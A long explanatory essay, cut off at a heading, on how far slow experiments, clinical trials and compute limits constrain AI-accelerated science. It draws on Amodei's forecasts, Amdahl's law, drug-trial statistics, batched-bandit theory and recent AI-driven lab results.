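An AI that runs a company's laboratories with the owners' approval can experiment openly, but it still has to wait for the results. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic tried to estimate how much this waiting would slow science.

Amodei imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each think 10 to 100 times faster than a person. It has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. He rejected both the idea that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world within days and the idea that missing data and slow institutions would leave it with very little to add.

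### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Economists would say that its marginal return to pilots is low, and Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence in the same way. The marginal return to intelligence is how much more people achieve when intelligence rises and everything else stays the same, and it depends on what else is in short supply.

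Amodei lists five things that could hold back progress. First, the outside world runs at its own speed. Cells take days to grow no matter who runs the experiment (Kelly's point about calendar time), and many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict much further ahead than we can now. Fourth, laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts. Fifth, physics rules out others, such as travelling faster than light.

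He expects most of these limits to hold AI back at first and to matter less as it finds ways around them. A very intelligent AI can't get new collisions out of an old particle accelerator, but it can help build a bigger one. It might also invent a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

Amodei guesses that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene editor CRISPR. He thinks cleverer researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria contain CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.

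At ten times the usual rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years, counting from the arrival of the AI Dario Amodei describes. He was open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in that time, but he doubted that a hundred years of progress could happen in one, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work at the first attempt.

A cleverer biologist in 1990 might not have saved all 25 years in the CRISPR example, because some of that time was spent collecting data. In 2005 biologists recognised that parts of CRISPR matched the DNA of viruses, and they could do so partly because the databases of virus DNA had grown.

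### Too fast or too slow?

Niko McCarty, an editor and writer on biology, thinks Amodei gives too little attention to laboratory work. McCarty points out in *Levers for Biological Progress* that cloning a piece of DNA, a step in nearly every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week. Biologists often can't tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium until they try it. Finding out why an experiment failed can also be slow. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling its results.

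A better troubleshooter might have avoided part of that delay by suspecting the gasket in the first week. McCarty's suggestions also show how ingenuity can shorten a physical wait. A colony has to double about 30 times to grow from one cell to a billion. *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, doubles every 20 minutes at best and would take 10 hours. *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes and would take less than five hours. Human cells divide about once a day and would take a month, and for many questions about human disease, biologists can't use bacteria instead.

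Other readers found Amodei too cautious. He expected some of them to call his predictions tame, and wrote that they needed to "touch grass". One commentator replied that he seems to assume AI will become only two or three times as intelligent as the cleverest person, not a hundred times. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because something other than intelligence will soon limit progress. Whether he is right depends on how many experiments a much more intelligent AI would need.

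### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. The same arithmetic applies to any job with a fast part and a slow part. If thinking takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a drug programme lasts ten years and thinking takes up 30 per cent of that time. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the overall speedup *S* is 1/(0.7 + 0.03), about 1.37, and the programme takes 7.3 years. If thinking takes no time at all, *S* is 1/0.7, about 1.43, and the programme still takes seven years, finishing less than four months sooner than if thinking were ten times faster.

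Speeding up thinking alone could make the programme ten times faster only if thinking took at least 90 per cent of the time. Amodei's tenfold estimate doesn't depend on this, because it concerns how many discoveries biologists make in a year, and many projects can run at the same time.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job keeps the same steps. Suppose the seven years of waiting consist of three year-long rounds of laboratory work and four years of trials in people. An AI that only thought faster would still need all three rounds, but one that thought better might learn enough from the first to skip the other two, which would cut the waiting to five years.

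### Getting more from each experiment

The most important reply to Amdahl's law is that intelligence can raise the yield of experiments as well as shorten the gaps between them. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, according to Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). At that rate, a company that tests ten drugs a year gets one medicine. If five in ten succeeded because the company chose better candidates, it would get five, even though each trial would take just as long.

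If researchers have to test candidates one after another, a higher success rate also saves time. Raising the rate from one in ten to five in ten cuts the average number of attempts needed to find a drug that works from ten to two. With one year per attempt, the average wait falls from ten years to two, a far bigger saving than infinitely fast thinking gave above.

About one in ten drug candidates now succeeds, so choosing better candidates can raise the success rate at most tenfold. Better choices might also lead to better medicines, and that gain has no such simple limit.

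Medical diagnosis is a small-scale test of the same skill, because a doctor has to choose which question to ask or which test to order next. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI that month, also reports the results. The system and a group of generalist physicians could ask questions and order tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

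These scores combine choosing tests with interpreting them, so they don't show how much each contributed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 Microsoft preprint, reports that the same system spent about a fifth less on tests than physicians did, which suggests that it chose them well. However, every case had a known answer that existing tests could reveal. A researcher looking for the cause of Alzheimer's disease can't assume that existing tests will reveal it, and may have to invent a new one.

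### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

A drug usually goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 checks its safety in a small group, Phase 2 is the first real test of whether it works in patients, and Phase 3 confirms the result in a much larger number. ProMarket reports that about half of drugs have historically passed Phase 1 and about 40 per cent Phase 2, and Teslo puts the average for Phase 3 at 57.8 per cent. Together these give

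0.5 × 0.4 × 0.58 ≈ 0.12

or about the one in ten that Teslo cites.

Researchers at Boston Consulting Group studied about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached trials. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), they found that 80 to 90 per cent passed Phase 1, but only about 40 per cent passed Phase 2, the same as other drugs. If these molecules did as well as other drugs in Phase 3, about 20 per cent would succeed overall, instead of 12 per cent. That would be a real improvement, but well short of fivefold.

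Phase 2 is the bottleneck. As long as only 40 per cent of drugs pass it, no more than 40 per cent can succeed overall, however safe and well made they are. Later figures mostly support this. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compared small companies that used AI with similar companies that didn't. Over the latest three years, 75 per cent of the AI-assisted programmes passed Phase 1, a much higher share than in the other group, but the two groups passed Phase 2 at about the same rate.

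BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a more favourable comparison from the data firm PitchBook, which found a 40 per cent success rate in Phase 2 for companies built around AI, against 29 per cent for the whole industry. But those companies had completed only ten trials. Even if all ten were Phase 2 trials, a 29 per cent success rate would produce four or more successes by chance about a third of the time.

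This pattern probably arises because Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, whereas Phase 2 also tests the choice of biological target. Roland reports that most of the AI-assisted programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target researchers already knew about. Even a well-designed molecule won't help patients if blocking its target doesn't affect the disease.

Teslo thinks that better ideas about disease will need more data from people. Companies train most of their AI systems for drug development on data from cells and animals, which are imperfect models of human patients. Small early trials could supply better data, but they also take time. An AI can therefore raise the yield of trials only after learning from earlier ones, so the pace of trials limits how quickly this process can repeat.

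The record also lags behind the technology. The AI-developed drug that has got furthest is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico announced the molecule in early 2021, and according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), its Phase 3 trial began on 7 July 2026. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

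A drug in late trials today reflects the AI of about five years ago. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* makes a similar point about a cancer vaccine that enthusiasts credited to AI. The vaccine's first trial in people began in September 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. The results so far are good evidence that trials take a long time, but weak evidence about the drugs that 2026 models could design.

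### Why some trials take years

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials would take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo replied that Amodei confused a trial's chance of success with its length. Recruiting a thousand patients at ten hospitals takes just as long when the drug is good.

Her best example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile after menopause. Researchers have an unusually reliable animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 trials succeed. But these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between 500 million and a billion dollars, because researchers have to wait for enough bones to break. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late trials.

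Amodei's 2024 essay contains a better argument than the one Teslo criticised. He wrote that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to distinguish a small benefit from chance. Medical statistics supports him. Let *h* be the risk of a fracture with the new drug divided by the risk without it. By a standard formula, a trial needs to record about

31 / (ln *h*)²

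fractures to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. A drug that prevents a fifth of fractures (*h* = 0.8) needs about 630, and a drug that prevents half of them needs about 65. Suppose that 10,000 people take part, half of them on the drug, and that one person in a hundred would normally break a bone each year. The trial of the weaker drug takes about seven years, and that of the stronger one takes less than one.

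Teslo and Amodei are therefore talking about different improvements. A drug with a small benefit needs a long trial even if the benefit is certain, as in osteoporosis, while a large benefit can be shown quickly. But a new osteoporosis drug has to beat the medicines doctors already prescribe, and the fewer fractures patients have on those medicines, the longer a trial must run to record enough fractures for a comparison.

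The Covid vaccines show how fast testing can go when a treatment works very well. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it on 18 December. In the main trial, 185 people who received a placebo caught Covid, compared with 11 who received the vaccine. Designing the vaccine instantly would have shortened the roughly eleven-month process by only two days.

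Amodei thinks the mRNA vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months instead of nine. But participants in Moderna's trial received two doses four weeks apart, and the researchers only started counting cases two weeks after the second dose, six weeks after the first. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose to catch side effects. Approval within two months would have meant accepting weaker evidence, such as antibody levels in people's blood.

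Doctors can sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for the outcome that patients care about. In osteoporosis, bone density could stand in for fractures, but a campaign to have regulators accept it took 12 years, largely because drug companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for a standard that everyone could use. AI could help find new surrogates, but researchers usually have to wait for the real outcome at least once to confirm that a surrogate predicts it.

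Ageing is the extreme case of slow experiments. Teslo notes that a trial of an anti-ageing drug might have to follow people for decades. Amodei thinks AI could help double the human lifespan, but he admits in a footnote that nobody may know within the 5 to 10 years he considers whether it has.

Slow trials also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Better drug design would therefore probably help first with diseases where trials give results quickly.

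### Changes to the rules

Some delays in drug development have nothing to do with biology. Roland reports that drug development times in 2025 matched their ten-year high. Trials lasted longer, partly because companies struggled to recruit patients, and companies left longer gaps between trials. Better organisation could shorten both.

In the United States, a company usually needs to apply to both the FDA and an ethics board before it first gives a drug to people. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval, and the company notifies the regulator. Teslo's industry contacts say Australian trials start about twice as fast. She wants the United States to copy this system for most early trials, while leaving the FDA the power to stop unsafe ones.

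In June 2026 Amodei proposed that regulators let computer predictions of whether a drug is toxic replace some animal tests, accept more surrogate endpoints, and allow comparison groups built from existing data so that trials need fewer volunteers. He also wanted faster approval for treatments that work unusually well.

Actual changes have been smaller. The FDA announced in 2025 that it planned to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs, and it has published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications. Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI officer. None of these changes shortens the time that researchers must follow patients.

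### Cures within a decade?

Amodei's forecasts have become bolder since 2024. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's share sale, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years.

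Amodei was more careful in his 2024 essay, where he expected some rare cancers to persist and thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August he called the gap between promises and results the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own.

Shrivastav writes in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that developing a drug usually takes 10 to 12 years, much of it spent on testing and review. If testing took only six years, researchers would need to find treatments for all four conditions by about 2030 to get them to patients by late 2036. If every treatment worked as well as the Covid vaccines, testing might take a year or two, and researchers would have until about 2034 to find them. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI finding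 treatments soon and on those treatments working extremely well.

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed such forecasts as "complete BS". He said that his company had evaluated about 50 AI firms on a set of 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a usable drug on its own. That test covered the tools those firms had at the time, while Amodei's forecast is about much stronger ones. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, makes an objection that would also apply to stronger AI. In the institute's podcast *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* (2026), she argues that biology's complexity, poor data and badly designed incentives hold cancer research back more than a lack of intelligence does.

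### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a version of Amdahl's law for whole economies. They call two tasks complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with pilots and planes. When tasks are complements, the slowest one limits the overall pace. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) credits the first formal model of this idea to Michael Kremer, who in 1993 named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

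How strongly a slow task holds back the others depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. If a task accounts for a share *p* of the economy and improves by a factor *s*, a common formula says that total output rises by a factor of

((1 − *p*) + *p* · *s*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

This is exactly Amdahl's law when σ is one half. As σ approaches one, it becomes *s*^*p*, which has no upper limit. The table compares the two when thinking has a 30 per cent share.

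| Thinking improves by a factor of | Output rises by a factor of (σ = ½) | Output rises by a factor of (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 63 |

Much of the disagreement about slow experiments is about which column is closer to the truth. If thought can't replace experiments, even a millionfold improvement in thinking raises output by less than half, but if it can replace them moderately well, the gains keep growing as thinking improves.

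Charles Jones, the economist best known for this view, thinks the past supports the first column. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, and Jones calculates that an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

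Computers, however, could do only a few tasks, whereas AI may learn to do most tasks. By Amdahl's law, the gain is at most 1.4-fold when machines do 30 per cent of the work, tenfold at 90 per cent and a hundredfold at 99 per cent. Jones (2026) accepts this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and concludes that the large gains will arrive late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

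Estimates of when growth will speed up differ enormously. Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), used a model of past automation in the United States to forecast growth. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they forecast that output will be about 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become noticeable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, the economy is growing 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30 per cent, expecting machines to take over tasks much sooner. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues included weak links in their model and found that runaway growth can still happen if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

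Automation can shorten only some of the delays in biology. Machines may one day fill in forms, recruit patients and decide what to test next. But automation doesn't speed up an experiment waiting for human cells that divide once a day, or for fractures that patients might have next year. Researchers can shorten these waits only by finding a faster-dividing cell, an earlier sign of the disease, or a treatment so effective that a short trial is enough.

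Jones adds that weak links can make AI more dangerous even while they delay its benefits. A new medicine must pass every stage of development before it helps anyone, but someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one link, for example by hacking a virology laboratory.

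## How much time can parallel experiments save?

Researchers who cannot speed up an experiment can often run many of them at once. A thousand incubators cannot make a cell culture grow faster, but in the same month they can produce a thousand results instead of one. How much time this saves depends on whether the researchers could have planned all the experiments at the start. They can easily plan to test every compound on a shelf, but they usually can't plan all the experiments needed to find out why one of the compounds works, because the choice of the second experiment depends on the result of the first.

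### Two searches through a million candidates

Suppose a pharmacologist has a million doses of a drug, arranged from weakest to strongest, and wants the weakest one that works. She knows that the strongest dose works, and each test takes a week. If she can run only one test at a time, she should start in the middle. If that dose works, she tries the middle of the weaker half, and if it fails, the middle of the stronger half. Each test halves the number of candidates, so she needs 20 weeks to narrow a million doses to one.

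With more equipment, she can test every thousandth dose in the first week, which takes 999 tests and identifies the block of 1,000 doses that contains the answer. In the second week, she finds the answer with 999 tests inside that block. The search is ten times faster, but it takes 1,998 tests instead of 20, about a hundred times as many.

| Weeks | Tests per week | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
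| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |

Running *k* tests a week makes the search log₂(*k* + 1) times as fast as running one. Cutting the search from 20 weeks to six takes fewer than three times as many tests in total, but cutting it from two weeks to one takes 500 times as many.

Now suppose that a blood bank has a million samples, exactly one of which contains a virus, and that a test can detect the virus in a mixture of samples. The staff number the samples from 0 to 999,999 in binary, which takes 20 digits. They make one pool for each digit, and put a drop from a sample into the pool if that digit of its number is 1. With eight samples and three pools, a positive result in pools 1 and 3 and a negative one in pool 2 would spell 101, which is sample 5. With a million samples, 20 pools identify the infected one, and the staff can test all 20 at the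 same time. (The same numbering trick reduced the number of experiments needed to untangle causes.)

Both searches need at least 20 yes-or-no answers, but the pharmacologist's tests give overlapping information when she runs them together. If dose 500,000 works, she learns nothing from also testing dose 750,000. Twenty doses tested at once can give only 21 different sets of results, whereas 20 pools can give more than a million.

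The blood bank's method is fragile. Each pool mixes up to half a million samples, which would dilute most viruses too much to detect. Also, if samples 1 (001) and 4 (100) were both infected, pools 1 and 3 would be positive, and the staff would wrongly identify sample 5 (101) as the infected one. They would need extra pools or a second round of tests to rule this out.

Answering many questions with one experiment can save more time than building a thousand laboratories. Biologists do this when they grow millions of cells in one dish, with different genes switched off in different cells, then read the cells' DNA to see which ones survived.

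### How many rounds are enough?

Many problems fall between these two extremes, and statisticians have worked out how much a researcher loses by learning in a few rounds instead of step by step. They model this as a bandit problem. For example, a doctor has two treatments and *T* patients, and has to find out which treatment is better while treating them. Her regret is the expected number of cures lost by not giving everyone the better treatment from the start.

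If the doctor sees each result before she treats the next patient, the best guarantee she can have against the worst case is a regret that grows in proportion to √*T*. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, asked what happens when she sees results only at the end of each of *M* batches. The best guarantee is then about

*T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)))

leaving out constants and factors that grow only with the logarithm of *T*. They found a simple policy that achieves this, and proved that no policy with *M* batches can do substantially better in the worst case. The table gives the approximate scale of the regret for a million patients.

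| Batches | Regret | For a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T* | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | *T*^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | *T*^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | *T*^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| One per patient | √*T* | 1,000 |

The second batch removes about 99 per cent of the loss, and with five batches the doctor does almost as well as if she had learned from each patient before treating the next.

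The figure for two batches comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the doctor splits the first *n* of *T* patients between the treatments and gives everyone else whichever did better. If one treatment is much worse, she loses up to about *n* cures in the first batch. If the treatments differ by only about 1/√*n*, she can easily pick the wrong one and lose about *T*/√*n* cures among the remaining patients. The two losses are equal when *n* is *T*^(2/3). For a million patients, that means a first batch of 10,000.

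Each batch also needs to be larger than the last. With three batches, the doctor should make her first decision after roughly 2,700 patients and her second after roughly 139,000. With five equal batches, she would give the worse treatment to 100,000 people before seeing any results, even if a few hundred patients would have been enough to show that it was worse.

Bringing the regret down to about √*T* takes roughly log₂(ln *T*) batches, or about four for a million patients. Squaring the number of patients adds only one more batch. A doctor who wants to do nearly as well as possible for every size of difference, not only in the worst case, needs more batches, up to a number proportional to ln *T*. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extended both results to any number of treatments. They also found that choosing the size of each batch after seeing the earlier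 results hardly helps.

In practice, running an experiment in a few rounds instead of many can save decades. Perchet and colleagues describe a study that checked patients for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment. With their batch sizes, the study would take a year and a half, while a more adaptive method would use as many as 56 batches and take 28 years. In their simulations, the adaptive method usually lost somewhat fewer cures, but for some numbers of patients, five well-chosen batches did better than the adaptive method's fifty or so.

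The limit on regret applies to any doctor who starts out not knowing which treatment is better, however intelligent she is. A more knowledgeable doctor might start with better treatments or a good idea of which one is best. The model also includes only treatments that exist at the start. Scientists often think of the next thing to test only after a surprising result, and the theory does not cover how many rounds that takes.

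### Automated laboratories

Robots can run far more experiments per round than people can, but someone still has to work out what the results mean. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and identified the products with X-rays. In 17 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes for 58 materials predicted by computer, and the researchers reported that it made 41 of them. Recipes based on published work produced 35, and recipes revised after earlier failures produced the other six.

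In 2024 a group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two thirds of its successes were probably known compounds with a disordered arrangement of atoms, which the software had mistaken for ordered ones. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the A-Lab as a demonstration of what automation could do. The A-Lab had made samples quickly but was weaker at checking what they were.

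Some newer laboratories also spend less time waiting. In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University described one that makes tiny light-emitting crystals in a moving stream of liquid. Earlier versions waited up to an hour for each reaction to finish. The new one keeps changing the ingredients and takes a measurement every half second, so it collects at least ten times as much data.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method uses the contents of broken-open cells, so there is no wait for living cells to grow. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost per gram of protein by 40 per cent compared with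 the previous best. Testing about 6,000 mixtures at a time suits this problem well because the mixtures differ only in their proportions of known ingredients. The result is for one much-studied fluorescent protein, and a simpler search program might have found part of the saving with the same robots.

One round of parallel experiments is sometimes enough. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude designed small proteins to stick to 15 target proteins, a common first step in making a drug. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs and found that 354 worked, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 per cent of designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical project. Each Claude session took 24 to 48 hours, while specialists have historically needed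 weeks or months per target.

Testing then became the slow part. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that the company took under three weeks to test 1,260 designs. Instantaneous design would now save only a day or two.

Claude's one failure also shows a limit of running tests in parallel. None of its 90 designs for a protein called MBP worked. If each design had an independent one in four chance of working, the odds of all 90 failing would be less than one in 100 billion. The designs must have failed for a shared reason, probably because, as Anthropic suggests, MBP is flexible and its smooth surface gives other proteins little to bind to. Another thousand designs of the same kind might also have failed.

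### 950 copies of Claude read old DNA data

Parallel work saves the most time when the data already exist, because nobody has to wait for an experiment. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in such data. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Copies of the model, called agents, then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent carried out each job and another reviewed it, and agents could open new jobs when they noticed something interesting.

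The 949 sessions processed 215.6 million tokens, or roughly 160 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than five working years to read that much. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 possible partner families and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why ordinary software might have missed the discovery. Search programs sort DNA by features that someone chose in advance, so they overlook unexpected ones. A human expert would notice these but cannot read billions of sequences, and the databases double in size every four years. An agent looking at the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a long run of evenly spaced repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR. The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, and Anthropic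 named it ART.

Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules, but have not shown that the enzyme is active. The search took less than a day, but working out the system's function will take a series of laboratory experiments, many of which will depend on earlier results.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already described the same patterns in unpublished work, which he told CNN was "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that human direction and earlier knowledge played a larger part than the company's description suggests. Anthropic said it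 had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

Outsiders cannot compare the two findings until Mestre publishes his. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a criticism that does not depend on who was first. He said that such systems handle "grunt work" well if specialists direct them, and pointed out that senior molecular biologists made up two thirds of the six-person team. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the direction they gave the agents as only "high-level", but choosing reverse transcriptases and judging the 19 reports took expertise. If Mestre is right, the agents did quickly what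 a doctoral researcher had also managed, so the case is better evidence that agents are fast than that they can do something people can't.

### When computers are the laboratory

Research on AI does not have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond. Someone with an idea for training a better model can write the program, run it and measure the result. The number of chips she has limits how many experiments she can run at once. If AI systems do the research, they also need chips to think, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between thinking and experiments.

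People disagree about whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) presents the pessimistic case before arguing against it. On many problems, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing as the last, so the return grows only with the logarithm of the effort. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gains ln 1,000, or about 6.908 units. Adding these to its effort raises the gain only to ln 1,006.908, or about 6.915, so its progress soon stops.

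Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each large improvement in our ancestors' brains. Unlike people, an AI could also reinvest its discoveries in its own thinking, by rewriting its software or moving to more computers. His fast scenario depends on the AI doing this "without the need to build new chip factories first", since a factory takes years to build. But we can't learn from the human record how quickly improvements to an AI's software would become harder to find, and that could decide which side is right.

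Ingenuity can get more work out of the same chips. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, made one step in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by about 1 per cent. Researchers can also stop unpromising runs early or test ideas on small models. A company with enough chips for 100 full-size training runs a year could instead do 100,000 runs at a thousandth of the size, but some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

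In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used figures from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, or how easily one can replace the other. Their basic model implied that researchers could replace computing fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest AI models, and so of the experiments needed to improve them, they found the opposite. The data do not yet show which estimate is right, partly because companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. The answer depends largely on how often researchers can trust a small experiment.

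Even with unlimited chips, part of training an AI model would remain sequential, because the model learns through a long series of small updates, each starting from the result of the last. More chips allow each update to use more data, but beyond some point the extra data barely improve the update.

### What more laboratories cannot shorten

Extra equipment can replace waiting when the event being studied happens at random. Suppose light bulbs of any age fail at a rate of one per 100,000 hours of use. An engineer who runs 1,000 bulbs for 1,000 hours gets a million hours of use and should see about ten failures. But if every bulb instead wears out after 5,000 hours, she will see no failures, even with a million bulbs, because none of them will be old enough.

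She could speed up the wear instead. Makers of medical devices often assume that materials age twice as fast for every 10 °C of extra heat. By that rule, a plastic kept at 55 °C for 15 months ages as much as it would in ten years at 25 °C. This works only if the heat speeds up the same changes that happen at room temperature, so the makers also have to age some samples at the normal rate to confirm it. Work done in parallel is also limited when one step depends on another, as when builders dig a tunnel from both ends but cannot lay track in a section they haven't dug.

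Chains of experiments are harder to shorten. Suppose a project needs ten month-long experiments in sequence, and each has four possible results that call for different next experiments. A laboratory could finish in one month by running every experiment that might be needed, but there are about 350,000 of them. If it instead ran each month's experiment alongside the four that might follow, it would complete two steps a month and finish in five months with 25 experiments.

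Intelligence helps because a researcher who can predict the result needs to prepare fewer next steps. If she is right 80 per cent of the time and runs only the most likely next experiment alongside the current one, she finishes in a little under six months on average, after about 11 experiments. But she can prepare only for results she has thought of. After an unexpected result, she has to go back to running one experiment at a time, at least until she understands it.

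In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put identical *E. coli* bacteria into twelve flasks and let them evolve, at six or seven generations a day. In 2003, after about 31,500 generations, the bacteria in one flask began to feed on citrate, a chemical that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Lenski's group had frozen samples along the way and restarted evolution from them. Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, which suggests that some other mutation had to come first. With twelve thousand flasks, Lenski might have seen the change sooner, but the bacteria in each flask would still have needed the first mutation before they could benefit from the next.

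## Has AI advanced fastest where no physical experiment is needed?

If slow experiments are what holds AI back, AI should advance fastest in fields that need none, such as games and mathematics, and more slowly where someone has to wait to see how cells, patients or traffic respond. By late 2026 the record roughly fit this prediction. But the real reason AI learns games and mathematics so quickly may be that a computer can tell almost at once who has won a game or whether a proof is valid.

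### Forty-four million games of chess

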